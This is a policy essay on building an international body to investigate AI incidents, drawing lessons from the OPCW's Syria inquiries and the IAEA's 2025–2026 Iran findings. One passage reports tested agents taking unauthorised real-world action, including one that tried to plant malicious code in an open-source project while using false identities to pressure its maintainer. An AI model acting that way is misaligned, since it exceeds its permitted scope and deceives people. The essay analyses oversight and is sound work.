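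A genuine document can mislead as effectively as a forged one. The day after the Dutch operation, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent that Western armies had once used, and Lavrov suggested that BZ was the poison. The OPCW explained within days that it had put the BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Giving this specific explanation was better than telling critics to trust the experts.

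### Safeguards for an AI inquiry

An AI inquiry should expect disagreement among its own staff and decide in advance how to handle it. A written procedure could work as follows:

1. An investigator who objects sets out the technical point and the evidence for it in a short paper.
2. The team leader replies in writing within ten working days.
3. If they still disagree, a specialist from outside the case reads both papers and the complete file.
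4. The final report states the objection and the reply, unless the objector withdraws it.

Everyone arguing over a point should see the same evidence, so that nobody can later dismiss a dissenter as uninformed. The procedure would take time, and a government could encourage one of its citizens to object at every stage. The procedure should therefore guarantee dissenters an answer but not give them a veto.

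The accused government will quote any minority view in the report. But in the Douma case, that government still got the dissent through leaks, without the FFM's reply. Secrecy also made the dissent look stronger than it was. While Whelan's draft was still unpublished, he was reported as saying that it described a "non chemical-related event", but the draft listed that as one of several possibilities.

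A second team should repeat the analysis independently, but sending that team copies of the logs and the model would risk exposing trade secrets and letting someone steal and misuse the model. Both teams could instead work in a secure facility in a neutral country and take away only their results. Other researchers would then have to trust two teams, which is still better than trusting one.

The inquiry could test its analysts as the OPCW tests its laboratories, by mixing a few forged transcripts in with the real ones. If a forgery leaked, it might look like suppressed evidence, as the BZ did. The inquiry should therefore deposit a sealed list of the forgeries with a neutral institution before the test begins.

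Publishing the data lets outsiders find mistakes, and investigators can remove names or withhold statements when witnesses don't consent. But publication also shows future forgers what investigators look for. The wood chemistry at Douma was persuasive partly because hardly anyone knew about it, and it is now public. Publishing a test that recognises a model by its outputs would similarly help attackers evade the test or imitate another model. Investigators could publish the results and error rates immediately, and share the test questions only with laboratories that agree to keep them secret.

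Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Investigators should publicly declare their nationality, past employers, shares and funding, including free access to a company's models. Declarations may not be enough. Whelan objects that the official who controlled access to Arias had been France's representative to the OPCW when France bombed Syria. An inquiry should keep a developer's former staff away from decisions about that developer, but they could still explain its systems in writing. This would exclude some of the best people for the job, and naming the investigators who remain may expose them to harassment. A sensible compromise would be to publish the names of senior staff and only the nationalities and interests of the rest.

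Staff also need to be able to complain to someone who does not report to the head of the inquiry. The tribunal that helped Whelan took about six years and could not rule on the science. Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticises the same tribunal's judgment on a World Health Organization official who reported retaliation after the organisation withdrew a report within a day of publication. An internal appeal board had thought him most likely entitled to whistleblower protection, but the tribunal did not recognise him as a whistleblower. An AI body could appoint an outside ombudsman with access to secret files and the power to suspend a punishment while reviewing a complaint. The ombudsman should also hear complaints from engineers lent to the inquiry by a company, without telling their employer. The drawbacks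 are that some complaints would be baseless and one more person would know the secrets.

Finally, anyone can now fabricate a convincing chat log, photograph or "suppressed" draft in minutes. For pictures from Douma, the IIT had a forensic institute check the metadata as well. AI investigators could deposit a hash of every draft and piece of evidence with a neutral institution on the day they create or receive it. If a supposed draft then appeared online, the institution could say whether it matched. The inquiry would have to accept that answer even when the leak was real and embarrassing, because people would take a refusal to check as an admission that it was real.

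## Referring a finding to political bodies: the nuclear record

Even after investigators have defended their finding against leaks and rival accounts, only governments can punish anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest record of asking them to do so. Its Board of Governors has been reporting states to the UN Security Council since 1991. It reported Iran in September 2026, 15 months after finding that Iran had broken its obligations. During those 15 months, Israel and the United States bombed the sites that inspectors most needed to see.

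### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to sign safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they aren't using nuclear material to make such weapons. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report breaches to the Director General, who informs the Board. The Board must then call on the state to remedy "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall report the non-compliance" to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance. On the Board's recommendation, the agency's General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority.

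The Board can choose whether to make a finding, because the statute says it "shall" act only on non-compliance "which it finds". The Arms Control Association calls the Board a political body and points out that the statute neither defines non-compliance nor gives criteria for finding it. A finding needs only a simple majority of those voting. The statute sets no deadline for the report, and according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take its steps one at a time or all at once.

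Article III.B.4 provides a second route. It requires the agency to notify the Security Council whenever its work raises questions within the Council's competence, whether or not there has been a breach.

### When inspectors cannot rule out diversion

Inspectors will rarely catch a state diverting safeguarded material, that is, using it for weapons. Paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement therefore also allows the Board to report a state if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

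Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this wording to negotiators who thought that diversion would usually be impossible to prove. In his view, "may" allows the Board to act without such proof, but does not allow it to find non-compliance and then not report it. The paragraph also protects the accused state by requiring the Board to consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide more.

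Carlson argues that the Board can't infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what happened to some material. The evidence must make diversion more likely than not. But refusing to cooperate is itself a serious breach, which the agency can establish without deciding whether the state is building a bomb. And if a state fails to declare material, the state must show that the reason was innocent.

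This is much harsher than the approach of the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which drew no conclusion from Syria's silence. But it is fairer than it sounds, because the state agreed in advance to account for its material. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to keep logs and hand them over after an incident. A developer that refused would breach the treaty even if nobody could show that its model had caused the damage. Without that requirement, investigators faced with a refusal would be in the same position as the IIT.

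Readers can easily mistake a finding on this ground for proof of a weapons programme. In *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak explained that an agency report on unverified material did not prove diversion.

### Which states the Board has reported

By 2022 the Board had reported six states. In two other cases it considered the breaches very serious but made no finding of non-compliance.

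| State | Year | Found non-compliance? | Reported to the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Yes | Yes |
| Romania | 1992 | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea | 1993 | Yes | Yes |
| Libya | 2004 | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | 2004 | No | No |
| Egypt | 2005–2008 | No | No |
| Iran | 2006 | Yes | Yes |
| Syria | 2011 | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | 2025 | Yes | Yes, in September 2026 |

South Korea and Egypt had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities, which Carlson attributes to poor training, regulators who lacked independence and a weak safeguards culture. He thinks the Board should ask how much material was involved, whether it fitted a plausible route to a bomb, and whether the state had done research that could help make weapons. These are sensible questions, but states have never formally agreed on them. South Korea is an American ally and Egypt has long received American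 military aid, so governments hostile to Washington can easily suspect favouritism. Agreed criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

Iran's first case took almost ten years to resolve. The Security Council passed six resolutions on it between 2006 and 2010, one of which required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that Iran and the IAEA agreed in August 2007 on a plan to resolve the open questions, and that the Director General issued a final assessment in December 2015. By then Iran had agreed with the main powers to limit enrichment in return for the lifting of most UN sanctions.

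### The finding of June 2025

The second case began with traces of processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared. In a report dated 31 May 2025, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The sites had belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept unknown material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when somebody removed it. Grossi could not say whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden elsewhere.

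The Board had already passed five resolutions since June 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 it adopted a sixth, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which made three separate findings:

- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C.
- The agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, the ground in paragraph 19.
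- Grossi's inability to give an assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council, the ground in Article III.B.4.

Any of the three could have supported a report to the Council, but the Board postponed it. In its resolution, the Board said only that it would address "the timing and content" of the report, and it backed the talks then under way between the United States and Iran. According to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*, 19 of the 35 members voted for the resolution.

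The finding was well supported but narrow, since it was about old activities and Iran's failure to explain them. Governments were more worried about Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for weapons. The resolution expressed concern about how fast Iran was accumulating this material, but inspectors could still measure it, and the non-compliance finding wasn't based on it.

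Iran complains that the agency reopens issues it has already settled, and the final assessment of 2015 gives this complaint some basis. But if the agency settled an issue without knowing about hidden material, inspectors should still be able to ask about that material later. A closed air-crash investigation should likewise be reopened when new evidence appears.

### The bombing that followed

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote. The United States hit three of them on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The agency stopped its verification work as soon as the attacks began, and at the end of the month it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety.

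Readers could infer from the sequence that the Board had licensed the attack. Iran has accused the agency of helping its enemies in several ways. In a note that Mehr News Agency's *ايران* published in September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna said that Grossi had ignored warnings of an attack, including a letter dated 11 June 2025, and then failed to condemn the bombing. It also said he had made political statements that people with hostile intentions could exploit. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused Iran's enemies of attacking its facilities, disrupting inspections and then using the disruption "as a pretext" for another resolution, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

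Grossi told the Board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. As Tabnak renders his later report, this is a statement of principle that doesn't condemn Israel or the United States by name. The agency has reasons to be cautious because it needs both sides to cooperate, but Iran is right that the statement is less than a condemnation.

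The finding is unlikely to have caused the attack. A 12-day air campaign takes far more than a day to prepare, and the resolution didn't authorise force or find that Iran was building a bomb. But the finding might have affected when the attack began, and it gave the attackers a recent official document to cite. The Board couldn't have prevented that, but it could have stated in the resolution that a finding of non-compliance does not justify force. Any body that names states after AI incidents should include that statement in its founding text, before anyone knows which states it will protect.

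### How UN sanctions returned

The Security Council's sanctions came back in September 2025 without a referral from the Board. Britain, France and Germany used snapback, a procedure the Council created in Resolution 2231 when it endorsed the 2015 agreement. Under this procedure, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

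Snapback reversed the effect of the veto. Russia and China can normally protect Iran by vetoing a draft resolution that imposes sanctions. This time the draft would have kept sanctions off, so any permanent member critical of Iran could have vetoed it. No veto was needed, because the draft won only 4 votes on 19 September, with 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

Britain says the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025 and regards all six earlier resolutions as back in force. It based its complaint on Iran's failure to keep the 2015 agreement, a ground legally separate from the Board's finding. Russia and China dispute the procedure, and Iran considers the sanctions void. If governments ignore the restored sanctions, the procedure will have achieved less than its drafters intended. But it could overcome disagreement among the great powers, which the Board's later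 referral could not, because those powers had agreed on the consequences ten years earlier.

### Fifteen months from finding to report

The Board passed three more resolutions before and after a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. Iran responded to each one by rejecting it or reducing cooperation:

| Resolution | What the Board did | How Iran responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance but postponed the report | Announced that it would expand enrichment |
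| 20 November 2025 | Asked for a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges | Cancelled an inspection agreement the same day |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the finding and postponed the report again | Accused the Board of whitewashing American attacks |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Rejected the decision as unlawful and political |

The agreement that Iran cancelled was the most promising attempt to restore inspections. On 2 July 2025, Iran's president had signed a law, passed by parliament, suspending cooperation with the agency. Press TV's *Iran, IAEA reach agreement on resuming cooperation* (2025) describes the law as a protest against an earlier resolution. Grossi replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement. On 9 September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister nevertheless signed a framework in Cairo for notifications and inspections at all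 the declared sites, including the bombed ones. The framework lasted ten weeks, and Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, links its end to the Board's November resolution. That resolution gave Iran a reason to withdraw, though Iran may already have been looking for one.

The Board had another opportunity to refer Iran to the Council in June 2026. Its resolution that month did not do so, although Western officials had earlier discussed a referral, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. Within two weeks, the two sides in the war had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it. Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites, and by early September the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again.

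The Board then voted to report Iran. One member could not vote because it was behind with its payments. IntelliNews reports that the Director General was to send the Council the new resolution, the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report.

The agency's voting rule made a large difference. If the Board had used the rule of the OPCW's Executive Council, two thirds of all members, it would have needed:

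35 × ⅔ ≈ 23.3, so 24 votes

The three resolutions that found, repeated or reported Iran's non-compliance received 19, 21 and 23 votes, so all three would have failed under a stricter voting rule. A simple majority makes it easier to act, but the accused state can then point to the members that did not vote in favour. Iran's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, noted that about a third of the Board had opposed the referral or withheld support. His figure was correct, though only three members voted against.

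### Whether the attacks excuse Iran

Baghaei also denied that Iran had been in non-compliance and said the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. The attacks can't explain the original finding, which the Board made before they began and which concerned failures since 2019.

The argument is stronger for the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador said that continuing military operations made safe access for inspectors impossible. The model safeguards agreement covers a similar situation. A state with good reason to restrict access temporarily, such as a major safety problem, must promptly work out with the agency another way to do the checks. Nobody had used this rule by 2022. Carlson judges whether a state is refusing to cooperate by whether it has made a good-faith effort to find an alternative.

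Iran has done badly by that test. It could have sent the agency a written account of its uranium without letting anyone into a damaged building, but Grossi reports receiving no information on declared material or facilities apart from the Bushehr power plant. Iran might reply that a list of locations would help an enemy choose targets. The agency could then ask first for quantities and chemical forms, and for locations only after a ceasefire. The November 2025 resolution called for all three together.

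The Board has also made its own position harder to defend. The United States sponsored resolutions demanding access to sites it had bombed. In the June 2026 resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board regrets that the agency has been unable to verify Iran's material for a year but never mentions the attacks. The Secretariat was more balanced. In its November 2026 report, it insisted on access but also acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Board could have acknowledged this too without weakening any of its demands.

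### The position in late November 2026

The referral has not got inspectors back into the bombed sites. When the Board voted, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" because he expected Russia and China to protect Iran in the Council (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). When the Council met on 27 October, Grossi again asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic.

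*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

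Accounts differ on how much inspectors have seen since June 2025. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited Iran only once, at Bushehr in September 2026. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says Iran allowed access to several undamaged sites until late 2025. JNS may have applied a figure for the latest quarter to the whole period. Either way, inspectors have not seen the stock of 60% uranium since the first attacks, and they have never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan.

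According to FDD, Iran has kept Bushehr open to inspectors because Russia insists on it. The plant runs on Russian uranium, so Russia has a reason to want inspections and some means of getting them. The government best placed to obtain access had therefore voted against the referral. Investigators of an AI incident might similarly get further through a country that sells the suspected state its chips or data centres than through the Security Council.

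### How the OPCW penalised Syria

The OPCW's members acted faster against Syria, and they did it themselves. The IIT published its first findings in April 2020. Three months later the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things, which HSToday lists:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah in March 2017;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and the facilities that produced them;
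- resolve every outstanding question about its original declaration.

The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at the Shayrat and Hama airbases. If Syria failed to comply, the Council would recommend that the Conference of the States Parties take action.

Syria did none of the three things. On 21 April 2021, just over a year after the IIT's report, the Conference, where no state has a veto, suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. But losing a vote at the OPCW does a government little harm. Assad's government hadn't met the demands when it fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 the Secretariat was still waiting until it was safe enough to carry out the airbase inspections.

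The 2021 decision also proved too rigid, because it allowed the Conference to restore Syria's rights only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures. The new government inherited both this condition and its predecessor's hidden weapons. In November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council decide whether to restore the rights, "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent.

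Six months later the new government was cooperating but still far from meeting the original terms. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that the government had completed none of the measures by 24 May, that 19 of 26 questions about the old declaration remained open, and that more than 100 undeclared locations might have been involved in the programme. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible, partly because of Israeli airstrikes (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Under the 2021 condition, even a government that had opened its archives might therefore never have regained its vote.

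Syria has since recovered its rights. Relaxing the condition was reasonable, but the members did it by making an exception for a government they liked better. They could have avoided the exception by allowing in 2021 for the penalty to be lifted in stages, for example by restoring some rights in return for full access and the rest after inspectors had checked the known sites.

The IAEA can also suspend a member without going through the Security Council. Neither the June 2025 nor the June 2026 resolution recommended suspending Iran. Syria's experience suggests that suspension would have achieved little, and Iran could have used it as another reason to keep inspectors out.

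### Separating the report from the judgment

Both organisations let technical staff establish facts and leave governments to decide what the facts mean for a state's obligations. This keeps the findings independent of the vote. If the Board had rejected the June 2025 resolution, Grossi's conclusions about Turquzabad would have been just as well founded, and another government or a later Board could still have used them. Inspectors also don't have to decide whether including a sentence in their report justifies risking a war or a failed negotiation.

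The protection is incomplete. The IAEA's statute forbids the Director General to take outside instructions, but it also has the Board appoint him every four years and places him under the Board's authority. Iran's criticism of Director General Grossi shows that an accused state may blame the official as well as the governments that voted.

The two organisations also divide technical findings from political decisions differently. The IIT names whoever carried out an attack, and the OPCW's members decide only whether the state broke the convention and what to do about it. The IAEA's Board has a wider choice, since it decides whether unexplained uranium amounts to non-compliance at all. The OPCW's division is better for attribution. Leaving the decision to a political body is tolerable when the question is how serious a breach is, but it would be a poor way to decide whose AI agent shut down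 a hospital, because a vote among interested governments is not evidence of who did it.

Politics affects the IAEA's process mainly through timing. The Board left out the referral while the United States and Iran were talking in June 2025, and again shortly before the memorandum of June 2026. It made the referral once fighting had resumed. Nothing in Iran's record on the undeclared sites had changed enough to explain those dates, so the sponsors were probably using the referral as a bargaining tool. Their motive was reasonable, because the threat of a referral is useful only until it is carried out. But Article XII.C describes the referral as a duty, and Iran could fairly ask why the Board had waited 15 months to make it.

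A deadline would reduce this problem. A rule could require the Board to send its report within 90 days of a finding unless it voted publicly to wait and gave its reasons. But members who wanted to keep negotiating might then refuse to make a finding at all, and states like South Korea and Egypt would avoid findings more often.

It may be better to send the facts automatically and put only the judgment about them to a vote. The IAEA has moved in this direction. Its Director General now sends his quarterly reports on Iran to the Board and the Security Council at the same time, so the Council receives the inspectors' account whether or not the Board's members agree on how to classify the findings.

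## Building an investigation body for AI incidents

An investigation body for AI would start without the treaties, staff and member states that the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had long before they accused Syria or Iran of wrongdoing. In the autumn of 2026, governments and scientists proposed several forms of international oversight, mostly to set safety standards, check that developers follow them and collect incident reports. None of these plans includes investigating who caused an incident.

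### The proposals of autumn 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration on the control of frontier AI models on 21 September. It was backed by 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), though some reports call it a 22-country declaration. The leaders urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

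Støre compared the proposed international body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors start from material that a state has declared, and no state has declared its AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders' declaration creates no agency and defines no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

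Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He wanted to begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists eventually want to make public. The registry would give investigators earlier cases to compare with a new one, and the body could keep it without the power to enter data centres. CNA's *Scientists call for international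 body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. The signatories partly agree with him. In *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they blame some of the breaches on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

A worldwide treaty looks unlikely soon. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In November a UN committee approved a Russian-sponsored draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, but only by 79 votes to 57, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a framework with independent oversight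 by next year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support before a larger conference in May 2027.

### Legal basis and host

| Legal basis | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide treaty | It could oblige every member to preserve evidence and give access | It would take years, and the United States opposes global regulation |
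| A majority decision in an existing organisation | No state can veto it | No existing AI treaty, including the Council of Europe's, provides for investigators |
| An agreement among willing states | It could start soon and would bind its members | The states most likely to accuse one another may stay out |
| A private consortium | It needs no government's approval | It cannot compel anyone |

Proposals for a body to attribute cyberattacks have favoured making it private. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. *Stateless Attribution*, published the same year by the American research institute RAND, proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts with no government members. Neither plan produced a body with a recognised role in disputes between states. Excluding governments avoids the complaint that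 the accuser is also the judge, but it leaves the body without their legal powers. That would matter more for AI incidents, where a company may refuse to hand over its logs.

An agreement among willing states is the best starting point, if it includes countries with large data centres. An attacker can choose which country's servers to use, and investigators can often learn more from the host country than from the attacker's government. The September declaration is promising in this respect because its signatories include Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

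The body could have a small secretariat in a country without a leading AI developer. Balakrishnan suggested the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards, but writing standards is very different work from investigating a government. The founding text should explicitly grant the power to attribute and make refusing access a breach in its own right. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest treating a refusal as a procedural violation.

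### Who can start an inquiry, and for what

A victim state should be able to start an inquiry without a vote, because logs may disappear while governments negotiate. However, a state could use false alarms to look into a rival's companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against similar abuse when one member demands a "challenge inspection" of another. Its Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with the votes of three quarters of its members. No member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it works, but an accused state would find it much harder to win a vote to stop an inquiry than a vote to prevent one from starting. The head of the AI body should also be able to open a preliminary inquiry, in case the victim is afraid to ask.

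Existing reporting rules set very different thresholds for severity. One threshold in California's SB 53 is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that closed a small country's hospitals for a day might fall short of both. EU rules for financial firms use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and effects in at least two member states. The EU's AI Act covers serious harm to health, but Gomez and colleagues note that developers have no measurable test for what counts as serious.

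Gomez and colleagues would call for immediate international coordination, even if no harm had occurred, when an AI system helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's parameters, or a developer lost control of its model. Other incidents would have to reach one of the top two levels of a five-level severity scale and require cooperation across borders to contain. They also group smaller incidents that share a root cause. Their criteria are a better template than SB 53's, which count the theft of a model's parameters as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

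In October the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes this as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits set by its task or by human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The definition would work badly as a trigger for an inquiry, because nobody knows in the first hours whether a person directed the agent. It would be more useful as one possible conclusion of the inquiry.

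Near misses also deserve attention. In July, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused and no harm resulted, so a body that investigates only after harm occurs would have learned nothing from the case. Most near misses would need only a short technical review, leaving full inquiries for serious harm.

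### Preserving and reading the evidence

The body should need much less evidence to order a company to preserve records than to open an inquiry. It could ask companies to keep their records voluntarily, order them to after an incident, or require them to keep certain records all the time. Permanent storage is safest for investigators but expensive and intrusive for customers. A reasonable compromise is to require every company to store records for a short period, which the body can extend for named companies by 90 days at a time.

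Few governments could pass such an order on quickly. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* notes that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that the voluntary White House accord sets no reporting deadline. China has wide authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Each member of the body should therefore name one office that can be reached at any hour and has the legal power to freeze records.

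The reports could be short. The Eurasia Review article proposes recording the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, how people detected and stopped it, whom it affected, and under what conditions work resumed. It also recommends keeping observed behaviour separate from theories about the agent's intent, which would help investigators from rival countries agree at least on what happened.

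Written questions about a developer's records are the least intrusive way to investigate them, but the easiest for the developer to evade. Taking copies away gives investigators the most freedom but exposes the most secrets. The developer's government would probably accept, at most, letting investigators read and search the records on the company's premises, with a sealed copy kept at a neutral institution.

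Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check that states follow rules on AI:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

This system was designed for thousands of chips running for months. It might confirm which model a large company had trained, but it would usually miss someone running a modified copy on a few rented machines. The three technical methods also need substantial research before they are hard to evade. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, so a new body should begin with those.

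Account records may not establish who a customer is. In June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days.

### Investigators, tracks and readers

A permanent staff would be independent and build up experience, but might have little to do between incidents. Experts on call would cost less and know newer systems, though many would have ties to developers. The body could combine a small permanent core, to look after methods and evidence, with a list of outside specialists. Funding would limit both groups. Lee and Hedlin put the budget of the main American AI testing centre at just $15 million a year, and the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million a year.

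Borrowing a national institute's staff would be quicker, but a government can cut off a foreign institute's access to models. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the British institute early access and lifted the block only in October.

Two teams, one for causes and one for responsibility, are better than a single team. A single team would duplicate less work, but engineers would speak less freely to it. Both teams can share the logs, the model and the test results, but only the causes team should see the confidential interviews, as in aviation's Annex 13. The responsibility team can conduct its own interviews after warning witnesses how it may use their answers.

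The body should send a draft of its finding to the accused and affected states, give them 30 days to comment, and then send the finding to every member and release it to the public. Members would vote on how to respond, but not on whether the finding was true. If the finding went only to the UN Security Council, a permanent member could veto any sanctions based on it.

Rival governments will need some information long before an investigation reaches a finding. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.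 In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

When the two presidents met again on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A hotline is also easy to switch off. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended one in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. As a backup, the investigation body could pass on technical facts that both sides can check, such as the address of an attacking server.

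### The case against a new body

Governments treat their best AI models as strategic assets, and the United States and China may never admit foreign inspectors to a developer's offices. The OPCW inspects private chemical plants, so commercial secrecy doesn't always rule out inspections. But the 1998 American law on those inspections lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. An AI body should expect similar exceptions. It could still do useful work, because most inquiries would need the records of a few accounts over a few days, not the model's parameters or the developer's training methods.

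An inquiry can also leak secrets, and an evidence store with logs and models from several rival countries would attract intelligence services. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Evidence could be protected in a similar way, by requiring keys from the developer, the investigation body and a neutral state to open a sealed copy. Some risk would remain, because investigators would remember what they had read.

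Critics could also argue that a weak body is worse than none. A guilty government could ask everyone to wait for the inquiry, refuse to help it and then present an inconclusive report as an acquittal. The Soviet Union benefited in this way in 1983, when it hid Flight 007's recorders from ICAO. The body should therefore publish a preliminary report within 30 days, list every request that a government refused, and state that an inconclusive report does not clear anyone. Members should also remain free to investigate and respond on their own. If several inquiries in a row still produced nothing useful, it would be better to close the body.

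The strongest argument against an international body is that private and national investigators are often better. METR published its study of OpenAI's agents within a month, and few international organisations work that fast. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. She may be right about a developer that sells its models in Europe, since European regulators can fine it. They have much less influence over an operator in a hostile country who has downloaded a model. An international body should take only cases in which one side would dismiss the other's investigators, leave incidents within one country or between allies to others, and hire groups like METR for technical work.

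### An invented case: hospitals in state D

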